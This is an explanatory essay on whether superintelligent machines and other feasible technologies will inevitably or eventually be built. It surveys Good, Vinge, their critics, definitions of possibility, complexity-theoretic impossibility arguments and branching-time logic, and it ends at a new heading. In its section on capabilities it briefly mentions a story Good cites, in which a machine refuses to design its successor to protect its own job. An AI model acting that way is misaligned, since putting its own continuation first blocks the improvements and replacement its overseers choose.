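# Will Every Feasible Technology Be Built? Inevitable and Eventual Technological Achievement

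## The claim that whatever can be built will be built

The Singularity is a hypothetical period of rapid, hard-to-predict change that would begin once greater-than-human intelligence drives technological progress. Arguments that it is coming usually assume that technology will keep improving without a break, and that if a machine of superhuman intelligence is possible, for instance as a very large arrangement of computer chips, somebody will build it. Critics answer that neither assumption follows from what is known about physics or computers, and that people who make these arguments treat one possible course of history as the only one. Some defenders then retreat to the weaker claim that the Singularity will happen some day, though perhaps not soon or by the expected route.

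### Good's machine and Vinge's argument

The core idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a still better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human beings far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits Good with the basic argument and uses "singularity" as another name for the explosion.

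Good did not assume that anyone would pay for such a machine. He estimated that simulating a human brain and body would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that funders would offer more than a small fraction of that, and suspected that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, turned Good's idea into a forecast about the course of history. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) named four ways superhuman intelligence might appear: in a computer, in a large network of computers and their users, in people closely coupled to machines, or in people whom biologists had improved. His argument that one of these will happen has roughly these steps.

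1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades, and it will go on improving until it matches the brain and then passes it.
2. Minds can run on non-biological hardware.
3. Once people can make a machine as intelligent as themselves, they can make a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.
4. Every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage (economic, military, "even artistic") so large that a government which forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.
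5. Therefore, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

Vinge's evidence for these steps is uneven. He supported the first with the trend itself. For the second, he cited general agreement at a 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, but conceded that such a workshop was unlikely to attract many doubters and acknowledged the contrary arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle. He stated the fourth without qualification, writing that progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

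The conclusion is a conditional. The first three steps are meant to make it plausible that the Singularity *can* happen, and only the fourth argues that it will. But the fourth step only gives a reason to think that people will keep trying, and the one obstacle it addresses is prohibition. Even with every incentive and no law against them, people who try hard may fail to find the design, run out of money, or be interrupted by a war.

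### How Vinge thought it might not happen

The people at the 1992 workshop disagreed widely about how much computing a brain does. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that a single neuron does far more than people usually suppose, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if this second minority was right, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have some very powerful computers and seem to be in a golden age, but progress would have ended.

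This case is a problem for Vinge's own conditional, depending on what "can happen" means. The stalled world has the same physics as the other one, so a superhuman machine might be just as possible there, but nobody builds one. If "can happen" means only that the laws of nature allow it, Vinge has described a way in which the Singularity can happen and does not. If it means that people can bring it about with the tools and money they will actually have, the conditional is much easier to defend but much less informative, because the parties disagree about whether people can do that.

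Vinge (2007) returned to the subject in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody ever works out how to write the software. Large projects fail so badly that they have to be abandoned. Customers stop asking for faster chips because no one can exploit them, so manufacturers improve them more slowly. Research on materials then stagnates, partly because it lacks new computers to support it. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, ends even though no physical barrier is in sight. Better chips are feasible in this story, but manufacturers don't build them for lack of buyers.

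Vinge then sketched three longer futures. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007) summarises the first, "A Return to MADness" (MAD is mutually assured destruction), as a future in which nations under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation and fight the war one "bad afternoon", after which humanity dwindles to extinction. In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion and a peaceful, educated civilisation lasts for many thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge found more plausible than the Golden Age, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers.

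In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030", and Vinge (2010) still gave those dates to friends who asked whether things were on schedule. By then, though, he was calling the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, which is a much weaker claim than "if it can happen, it will". It excludes every future in which civilisation wrecks itself first, and it means only that the Singularity is more likely than any other remaining outcome.

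### The critique

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) give the most careful version of the objection. They distinguish people who think AI will certainly transform society, a group in which they include Vinge, from people who think only that it probably will. The first group has to show that non-biological intelligence is feasible, that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially, and has to be certain of all four. Fisher and Severini think such certainty comes more from faith in technology than from science. They accept that the probabilistic version is defensible. They also worry that states and companies that believe the outcome is inevitable will race to be first and so help to bring it about.

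In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) criticizes the assumption of unbroken progress, calling the line that leads to the Singularity a simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern. One of his examples is the brain-machine interface. In 2002 people could use one to send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40. Enthusiasts extended the curve and expected communication as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that the curve left out the great concentration needed to send the bits, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking.

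He also argues that Moore's Law described the industry so well partly because chip manufacturers adopted it as their plan and spent vast sums to keep to it. Such a trend lasts as long as people have reason to pay for it, and Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams is a story in which that reason disappears.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts on other grounds that progress is steady. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who holds that technological returns accelerate by something like a law, expects steady progress with occasional setbacks. Aaronson instead sees a history of malice, stupidity and greed with a few fragile victories, and he thinks people now have the means to end that history altogether.

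The other half of the critique concerns the chips. Suppose that some arrangement of ordinary processors, running some program, would be superintelligent. Superintelligence would then be physically possible, but someone would still have to find the right program among countless others, nearly all of them useless, pay to run it and decide to go ahead. Competition affects the decision and, to some extent, the funding. It affects the search only by putting more people to work on it, which helps if the search is of a manageable size and does very little otherwise.

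### "Some day"

A defender can grant nearly all of this and still hold that the capability will come some day. An achievement is *eventual* if it happens at some unspecified time on the course that history actually takes. It is *inevitable* if it happens on every course that history could still take, whatever people choose. The "some day" claim is about eventual achievement, so someone can believe it and still accept that things might have gone otherwise.

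Good's forecast shows that a prediction with a date can fail while the same prediction without one still stands. In 1965 he concluded that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1970) repeated the argument and expected the machine within a few decades. The century ended without one. Strictly, this does not prove him wrong, since events with a probability a little over one half often fail to happen. Nor does it count against the claim that someone will build such a machine some day, because that claim does not imply that anyone would do so by 2000.

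Many disagreements about the Singularity are about when it will happen. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued that brain science and AI were moving too slowly to reach it by 2045. The research group AI Impacts, reviewing his argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, remarked that slow progress and a long way to go are not enough to show whether a field will reach a given point by a given year. They are even weaker evidence about whether it will ever get there.

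No amount of waiting can refute a claim without a date, so its survival is only weak evidence for it. Missed dates do count against it a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 1965 gave a 60 per cent chance to the machine arriving by the end of the century, 30 per cent to a later arrival and 10 per cent to never. If the century ends without the machine, the first possibility is ruled out and the other two rise to 75 and 25 per cent. Confidence that the machine will arrive some day has dropped from 90 per cent to 75. The size of the drop depends on how much probability the person had given to arrival by the missed date.

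The undated claim would be false if the thing were proved impossible, or if people permanently lost the ability to do it before they had done it. Vinge's three futures differ in this respect. The nuclear war followed by extinction would make the claim false. The Wheel of Time may only delay the achievement, since each recovery gives people another chance, unless one of the disasters kills everyone. Vinge thought it reasonable that even in the Golden Age, which has no Singularity, the species would become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

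### Capabilities, technologies and uses

"It will be built" is also ambiguous because "it" may be a capability or a technology. A capability is something people can do with technology, such as crossing an ocean by air. A technology is a particular device, technique or process that lets them do it, such as an airship, a propeller aircraft or a jet. Good defined the ultraintelligent machine by its capability. He separately guessed that the technology would be a vast artificial neural network, whose units might communicate through tiny radio transmitters, but said he might be wrong about the network.

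Claims about capabilities are easier to satisfy, because one success by any route is enough. In 1993 Vinge gave the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, and in 2010 he called it one of the strongest arguments for the Singularity's likelihood. The argument is fair, but its strength depends on whether the routes fail independently. If each of his four routes has a 30 per cent chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. But Vinge says the first three all depend on better computer hardware. If those three succeed or fail together, there are in effect two routes, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

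The claim that people will build every technology they could build is much stronger than the claim that they will gain every capability they could gain, because once one device does a job well, people may never build its rivals. The best-known general thesis in this area, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, is about capabilities.

A technology that has been built may still go largely unused. Nordmann complains that he saw men walk on the moon "with little to come of it". People gained the capability, used it a few times and stopped. The Singularity requires more than that. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine *could* design better machines and that there *would* then unquestionably be an explosion, but the explosion also depends on something setting the machine to work. Good had noticed this gap, at least as a joke. He mentions a science-fiction story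 in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that it could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment. His reply does not address a more ordinary obstacle, which is that owners might keep a capable machine away from that kind of work.

The claim "if it can happen, it will" raises several questions. What does "can" mean, and does it cover things that nature allows but nobody could find or afford? How do "possible", "eventual" and "inevitable" differ when defined precisely, and does unlimited time turn a small yearly chance into a certainty? Is Bostrom's conjecture true, and how much does it leave open by being conditional on continued development? Does progress continue, and what drives it? The historical record bears on all of these questions because it includes inventions that several people made independently,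 inventions that came centuries later than they might have, techniques that whole societies lost, and feasible technologies that people decided against. A practical question is what anyone should do differently if they come to believe that a technology will arrive anyway.

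## What "feasible in principle" means

When Vinge wrote that the Singularity will happen if it can, "can" might have meant that the idea is free of contradiction, that physics permits it, that people could bring it about from what they know now, or that somebody would also be willing to pay for it. Each condition is harder to meet than the one before, so an argument that establishes one does not establish the harder ones.

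### Four grades of possibility

Something is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. A wheel that grinds corn for ever without wind, water or fuel is logically possible, but it is physically impossible because it would create energy from nothing.

Something is *permitted by physics*, or feasible in principle, if it is consistent with physical law and with the matter and energy available. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) uses "possible" in this sense, for technologies consistent with "physical laws and material constraints". Material constraints alone can rule something out. No law forbids a solid gold ball the size of the Moon, but the solar system does not contain enough gold. An exact living copy of Julius Caesar's brain, as it was on the morning of his assassination, is feasible in principle because that arrangement of atoms once existed. But nobody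 recorded the arrangement, and no known line of research would recover it.

Something is *reachable* if it is feasible in principle and people could find and afford the steps that lead to it from present knowledge. Caesar's brain is not reachable, but a steam-driven brass computer for keeping a bank's accounts is, since Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s and modern engineers could finish the work. Something is *affordable and wanted* if somebody able to pay for it prefers it to whatever else the money would buy. The brass computer doesn't meet this condition, because a cheap chip does the job better and no bank would buy the brass version.

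Physical law stays the same while knowledge, prices and preferences change. Transatlantic flight was as physically possible in 1800 as in 1919, when two British airmen made the first nonstop crossing, but in 1800 nobody knew how to build a light enough engine. Bostrom allows that a technology might also be feasible in principle but so difficult that people would never develop it, however long they tried.

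### Showing feasibility without building

The simplest way to show that physics permits a machine is to build it. For machines that nobody can build yet, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed a method that he called theoretical applied science and later exploratory engineering. The designer chooses a structure, works out its properties from established physics, by calculation or computer simulation, and checks whether it would do its job. Because nobody will manufacture the design soon, the designer can ignore cost and choose parts that are easy to analyse. Where a quantity is uncertain, the designer assumes an unfavourable value and leaves a wide margin. If the calculations or simulations show that an overbuilt version would work, something at least that good is possible. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky reasoned in much this way about rockets in 1903, more than half a century before the first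 satellite.

The method has two main weaknesses. A calculation covers only the effects that the designer thought to include, and without a prototype, no experiment can reveal the ones left out. The method also examines only the finished machine, not how to build it, so even a flawless analysis shows that the machine is feasible in principle but not that there is a way to build it. Bostrom concedes that the method will not always give a definite answer, but thinks it is arguably the best available.

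Drexler's test case was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by pressing reactive molecules into place instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) analyses designs for gears and bearings made of diamond-like material, a manipulator arm about 100 nanometres tall with about four million atoms, and a desktop factory of about a kilogram that would make roughly its own weight in products every hour.

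Heat is one of the main problems, because it makes the tip of any such arm tremble. If the arm holds its tip with stiffness *k*, the typical displacement is √(*k*_B*T*/*k*), where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, less than a seventh of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. A stiff enough arm would therefore rarely put a molecule in the wrong place.

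Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, raised two objections to the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that a chemical reaction involves perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved, and there is no room for enough manipulators to control them all. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would stick to the manipulator and could not be released.

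Drexler and several colleagues replied that their designs had no such fingers. The machine would hold one reactive molecule against the right spot, and the forces between the atoms would complete the reaction. They pointed to the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells by joining amino acids in a programmed order, without gripping every atom.

The two men argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley now granted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but objected that these work in water and cannot make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that the proposed factories would use neither water nor enzymes. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, and that Drexler had not identified a chemistry that would work.

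Smalley's finger objections fail because they concerned a device Drexler had not proposed. The ribosome also refutes any general claim that programmed molecular assembly is impossible. The objection about chemistry is stronger. An engineer can allow for uncertainty in a gear by making it thicker, but a reaction either yields the right product or it doesn't, and somebody has to check each one. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, and asked for experiments.

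Experiments have shown that some of the individual operations needed for the factory in *Nanosystems* are possible. In 2003 physicists at Osaka University used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others in, by mechanical force alone. In 2013 chemists led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester reported a molecular ring that travels along a thread, collects amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. But more than thirty years after the design, nobody has built a machine resembling the factory, and it remains unknown whether anyone can.

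### Deutsch's thesis

If physics permits the factory, the physicist David Deutsch would expect any remaining obstacle to be a lack of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that whatever the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. If some transformation of matter broke no law but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, its absence would be a regularity in nature, and regularities need explanations. Deutsch holds that the explanation would itself be a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

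Some of these regularities may not be laws. The lack of gold for the Moon-sized ball looks more like a fact about what happens to be nearby, though Deutsch would probably answer that people with enough knowledge could fetch more gold or make it. Even if the thesis is true, it is only about what people could do *if* they had the right knowledge, and it doesn't imply that they ever will have it.

If the owner of an encrypted file dies without writing down its 128-bit key, no law of nature forbids anyone else to know the key. It would fit on a scrap of paper, and someone who knew it could open the file in a moment. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Deutsch would not dispute any of this. The same book argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and describes societies that suppressed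 it for most of human history.

People searching for an intelligent program can tell when they are getting closer, unlike people searching for the key, because a key with most of its bits right still opens nothing. A partly intelligent program does part of the work, and its makers can measure the improvement and build on it. This makes success more likely than a count of all possible programs would suggest, but how much more likely is an empirical question that we can't answer from Deutsch's thesis.

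### The brain as an existence proof

One argument that human-level intelligence is physically possible does not depend on a detailed design or a general thesis about knowledge. Brains exist, so physics permits at least one arrangement of ordinary matter that thinks as well as a person. Concluding that chips could do the same requires further premises.

1. Human brains produce human-level intelligence.
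2. A brain is a finite physical system that obeys the same laws as everything else.
3. A computer can reproduce, closely enough, whatever processes in the brain produce the intelligence.
4. The available matter and energy would suffice for a computer that does this at a useful speed.
5. Therefore human-level intelligence on chips is feasible in principle.
6. The human brain is not the best possible, and the same processes could run faster, on a larger scale or in many copies.
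7. Therefore superintelligence on chips is feasible in principle.

Few people in this debate deny that brains are physical, but the premise about reproducing the brain's processes is much more contentious. Penrose denies it because he thinks human mathematical insight depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Searle denies that a program would understand anything, but a lack of understanding would not prevent it from designing machines, which is all that Good's definition requires.

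The premise about matter and energy has become easier to defend. The pessimists at Vinge's workshop thought the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. The fastest machines of the early 1990s performed about 10¹¹ operations a second, so even the pessimists' estimate puts the brain at about 10²¹. Half a million current AI chips can match that, though at lower numerical precision, and the largest data centres hold roughly that many chips.

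If all the premises hold, the argument establishes only feasibility in principle. Human brains were already an existence proof in Caesar's time, when no one could emulate them. Chalmers's version makes the extra step explicit with the premise that people *will* be able to emulate a brain, which is a prediction about history.

Evolution gives some reason to believe the prediction. It produced brains by blind variation and selection, so a search without foresight can find human-level intelligence. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and its success may still have been very unlikely. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that any creature able to ask whether intelligence evolved will find that it did on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere.

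### An argument that it is impossible

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that the brain is physical but conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can construct an adequate model of that system. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning roughly one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable space of possible states. They hold that mathematics can model such a system only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can do everything a mind does.

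The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average along one long history equals the average over all the histories it could have had. They borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical player wins and loses equally often, so their wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent a round over time, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

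Machine learning depends on a related assumption, that later cases will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Without it, a program that does well in training has no guarantee of doing well later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption never holds for human life, because both people and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

That removes the guarantee, but a program without a guarantee may still succeed. People also learn from a limited past and then meet situations unlike any before, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain responds adequately to these "without any preparation". So at least one finite physical system can handle new situations. To rule out machines that can, they would have to show that no program could behave as flexibly as the brain, but their argument is mostly about whether people can obtain a model of the brain. Just as an aeroplane flies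 without being a model of a bird, a machine could be intelligent without being a model of anybody's brain.

They also predict that AI systems will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Seventeen days after the date on their paper, OpenAI released a refutation, found by AI, of a central hypothesis in computer science. That refutation was certainly absent from the training material. They could reply that mathematics is a closed domain and that the real test is open-ended life among people, but that would be a narrower prediction than the one they made.

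Landgrebe and Smith's objections to simulating a brain are stronger. The usual argument that a brain can be simulated relies on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finitely realisable physical system. They point out that this principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the brain's governing equation and the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and that nobody can measure these. In their view, even a perfect copy would only repeat one history and could not predict an open environment.

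The point about measurement is a serious obstacle to copying a particular brain particle by particle. It is a weaker objection to building an intelligent machine, because thinking survives constant random motion among the brain's molecules and so cannot depend on the exact state of each one. The requirement about prediction is too strict, since a living brain also follows a single history and cannot predict an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith say that their thesis, that the models cannot be obtained in practice, is compatible with simulability in principle. On the scale used here, that is a claim about reachability. They show that nobody now knows how to write down a mind in equations, but they do not show that no machine will ever have a mind.

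### An argument that it is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more precise argument about reachability, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, in which case a program with human-like behaviour exists, but claim to prove that nobody can find it by machine learning in any realistic time.

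Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free records of what people do in different situations, can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and knows that a suitable program exists. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation that takes up to *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the behaviours that a person might show in that situation. If people might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000 possible ones, random guessing gives a human-like response 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to beat this rate by a margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia only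 has to succeed with non-negligible probability.

The proof is by contradiction. It uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives samples of bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1. The solver is promised that either some efficient program of limited size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and must decide which is true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could feed it the samples, test the resulting program on fresh ones, and answer "perfect" if the program beat chance. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, but earlier work had shown that problem to be intractable, so Ingenia's method cannot exist.

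Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the error in what the argument assumes about the data. The argument works only if the learning method can handle *any* distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw samples, including the peculiar ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia needs only a method that can handle human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves, for instance, nearly always obey the rules of chess. If a method learns very well from human behaviour but fails on Perfect-vs-Chance, as it might, there is no contradiction.

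Guerzhoy shows that the argument's mathematics holds unchanged when human behaviour is replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. If the argument were sound, no program could feasibly learn to classify those photographs, yet programs have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

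To repair the proof, someone would have to define the distribution of human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn, even for methods whose built-in assumptions suit it. People's ability to carry out complicated algorithms may not be enough to show this. People have small working memories and usually do such work on paper, and a record of the intermediate steps could make the learning much easier.

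Problems that are hard in the worst case are often not hard in practice. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is a textbook example of intractability, yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities and a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. An AI can be cleverer than people without solving every instance of a hard problem, if its approximate methods are better than theirs.

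Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They are right that anyone who says a search is certain to succeed in practice should explain how it could finish in a realistic time, which the brain argument does not do.

### Which assumption the proof depends on

In the Ingenia proof, calling Perfect-vs-Chance "intractable" assumes that some problems in NP have no fast randomised method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022) proves that a problem closely related to Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard under randomised reductions. The theorem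 implies that a fast randomised method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give one for every problem in NP.

The exact assumption is therefore that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This is slightly stronger than the conjecture that NP differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time without randomness. Most theorists think that BPP equals P, in which case the two assumptions are equivalent.

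Hirahara also notes that in the theorem's hard cases, it is easy to find *some* rule that fits the data, using the ordinary method for solving simultaneous linear equations, but hard to decide whether a much shorter program would do the same job. The difficulty thus comes from the size limit *K*. This makes the result less relevant to AI, because an engineer with memory to spare could avoid these cases by accepting a longer program. Cryptographic assumptions do imply that some data are hard to learn from even without a tight limit, but when Hirahara wrote, nobody had derived this from NP-hardness.

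The assumption that OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026 was a stronger one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three terms each. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*, like 2 raised to some fixed multiple of *n*. The AI's result, which came with a machine-checked proof, shows that an algorithm can solve the problem with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

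This does not affect the Ingenia proof. If, for illustration, the time grew like 2 to the power √*n*, a problem with 10,000 variables would take about 10³⁰ steps. That is far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ but still impractical, and the time would still grow faster than any polynomial. NP could therefore still lie outside BPP, and P versus NP remains open. But the refutation weakens claims about *how fast* the difficulty grows. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not imply such an amount, and deriving one usually meant assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

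A proof that P equals NP would do far more damage. Finding a short, fast program that fits a set of examples is the kind of search problem that such a proof would show to be solvable in polynomial time. Ingenia's task would then be solvable in polynomial time too, though the polynomial might still be too large for any computer people could afford to build.

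## Possible, eventual and inevitable as three different claims

Even a complete and affordable design for a superintelligent machine would prove only that some possible futures contain one, since people might never build it. The claim that they will build it is about the actual future, while the claim that they are bound to build it is about every possible future.

### A tree of futures

In 1958 Saul Kripke, then seventeen, wrote to the logician Arthur Prior that if the future is undetermined, time looks more like a tree than a line. The present has several possible next moments, each of which has several of its own, and so on. A branch is one complete course that history could take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), branches in the standard version divide only towards the future, because each moment has a single past.

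The tree makes the earlier definitions of "eventual" and "inevitable" exact. A capability is

- *possible* if at least one branch from the present reaches it,
- *eventual* if the branch that history actually follows reaches it,
- *inevitable* if every branch from the present reaches it.

Every branch starts from the present world, so "possible" here means reachable from it. Copying Caesar's brain is feasible in principle, but no branch includes it.

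```
                           +--> someone finds a design --> BUILT   * actual
        +--> research -----+
        |    continues     +--> funders lose interest ---> NEVER BUILT
now ----+
        |
        +--> war ends research --------------------------> NEVER BUILT
```

In this tree the capability is possible, and it is eventual because the starred branch reaches it, but it is not inevitable. If the star were on either of the other branches, the capability would still be possible today but would not be eventual.

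Temporal logic, which computer scientists use to check programs, has a short notation for these three claims. Let *p* stand for "people have the capability". F *p* means that *p* is true at some time along a given branch, E means "on some branch", and A means "on every branch". "Possible" is then EF *p*, "inevitable" is AF *p*, and "eventual" is F *p*, read along the actual branch. *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) defines a language in which A or E can stand in front of any statement about a single branch. *CTL syntax and semantics*, a course handout by Kfoury (2018), translates EF as "potentially" and AF as "inevitably". Because the actual branch is one of the branches, AF *p* implies F *p* and F *p* implies EF *p*, but neither converse holds.

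Even specialists confuse these claims. Leslie Lamport, who wrote *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* (1980), recalls a Stanford seminar where participants were confused by the word "always". The phrase "doesn't always" can describe either what will happen or what could happen. "It doesn't always rain" means that at some time the rain will stop, while "The program doesn't always produce the right answer" means only that it might produce a wrong one.

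Some philosophers doubt that there is an actual branch while the future is still open. Prior held that nothing is truly going to happen until it is "beyond stopping". On this view "will" means "will inevitably", so "eventual" and "inevitable" mean the same thing, and a forecast of anything avoidable is false when made. Most logicians now reject this view, partly because it does not fit the way people talk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, someone who says it will be sunny in London tomorrow means more than that it may be and less than that it must be. Malpass and Wawer defend a theory on which there is an actual future even if nothing yet determines it. Forecasts of technology require little more than that people can look back later and see whether the predicted thing happened.

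Possibility also changes with time. As long as one copy of a book survives, some branches contain a second copy. If a fire destroys the last copy, there may no longer be any such branches. Prior thought that philosophers who hear that something was possible should ask when.

### Always possible, never achieved

Suppose that a society has a finished design for a machine and decides each year whether to build it or wait. It could build the machine in any year, but on one branch of the tree it waits forever. On that branch, EF *p* is true at every moment and F *p* is false. A capability can therefore remain possible throughout history without anyone achieving it.

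van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, give a domestic example. Bob keeps ringing Alice. Each time she can pick up the phone or do something else, such as eat an apple. The connection is possible at every moment, but she may never answer, perhaps because she has broken up with him.

Getting from "always possible" to "will happen" requires what computer scientists call a fairness condition. In *Justness* (2019), fairness means that if something is possible often enough, it will happen. The condition removes certain branches from the tree, such as the one on which Alice ignores the phone for ever. If every remaining branch reaches the goal, the goal is inevitable on the pruned tree.

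*Weak fairness* requires only that people eventually take an option that, from some date on, stays open continuously. *Strong fairness* requires that they also eventually take an option that keeps closing, as long as it never stops reopening. This can be a lot to ask, as an example from van Glabbeek and Höfner shows. A clerk serves three windows in turn. Every day, a customer comes to the third window just after the clerk has begun at the first, and leaves just before the clerk finishes at the second. The clerk could go to the third window after finishing at the first, so there is a chance to serve the customer every day, but a clerk who sensibly takes the windows in order never does. Similarly, a technology might never be built if money for it were available only in years when the people able to build it had already committed themselves to something else.

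Van Glabbeek and Höfner prove that, in a system with finitely many possible situations, strong fairness applied to every step guarantees any goal that remains reachable from every situation the system can enter. An endless history with finitely many situations must return to at least one of them infinitely often. Suppose the goal is three steps away from that situation. The chance to take a step towards it keeps recurring, so by strong fairness people keep taking it, and a situation two steps from the goal also recurs infinitely often. By the same reasoning, they reach a situation one step away, and then the goal.

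Human history does not fit the theorem well. It can reach dead ends, after which the option never opens again and no fairness condition helps. It also never returns to exactly the same situation, because knowledge, populations and stocks of fuel all change, so a goal can recede. Van Glabbeek and Höfner describe a program that can finish only if a certain number comes down. Fairness makes the number fall now and then, but it may rise more often and so climb for ever. Similarly, a civilisation that collapsed repeatedly and found less coal that was easy to mine at each recovery might make some progress towards a capability in every cycle and still end each cycle further from it.

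An argument that a capability is inevitable because it is always possible therefore needs at least these premises:

1. History goes on without end, and no branch leads to a situation from which the capability is out of reach.
2. People at some time take any step towards it that is open to them again and again.
3. The capability does not keep receding as they approach.

The first premise already fails if a war like the one Vinge imagined could kill everyone before the machine exists.

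### What could make people take the option

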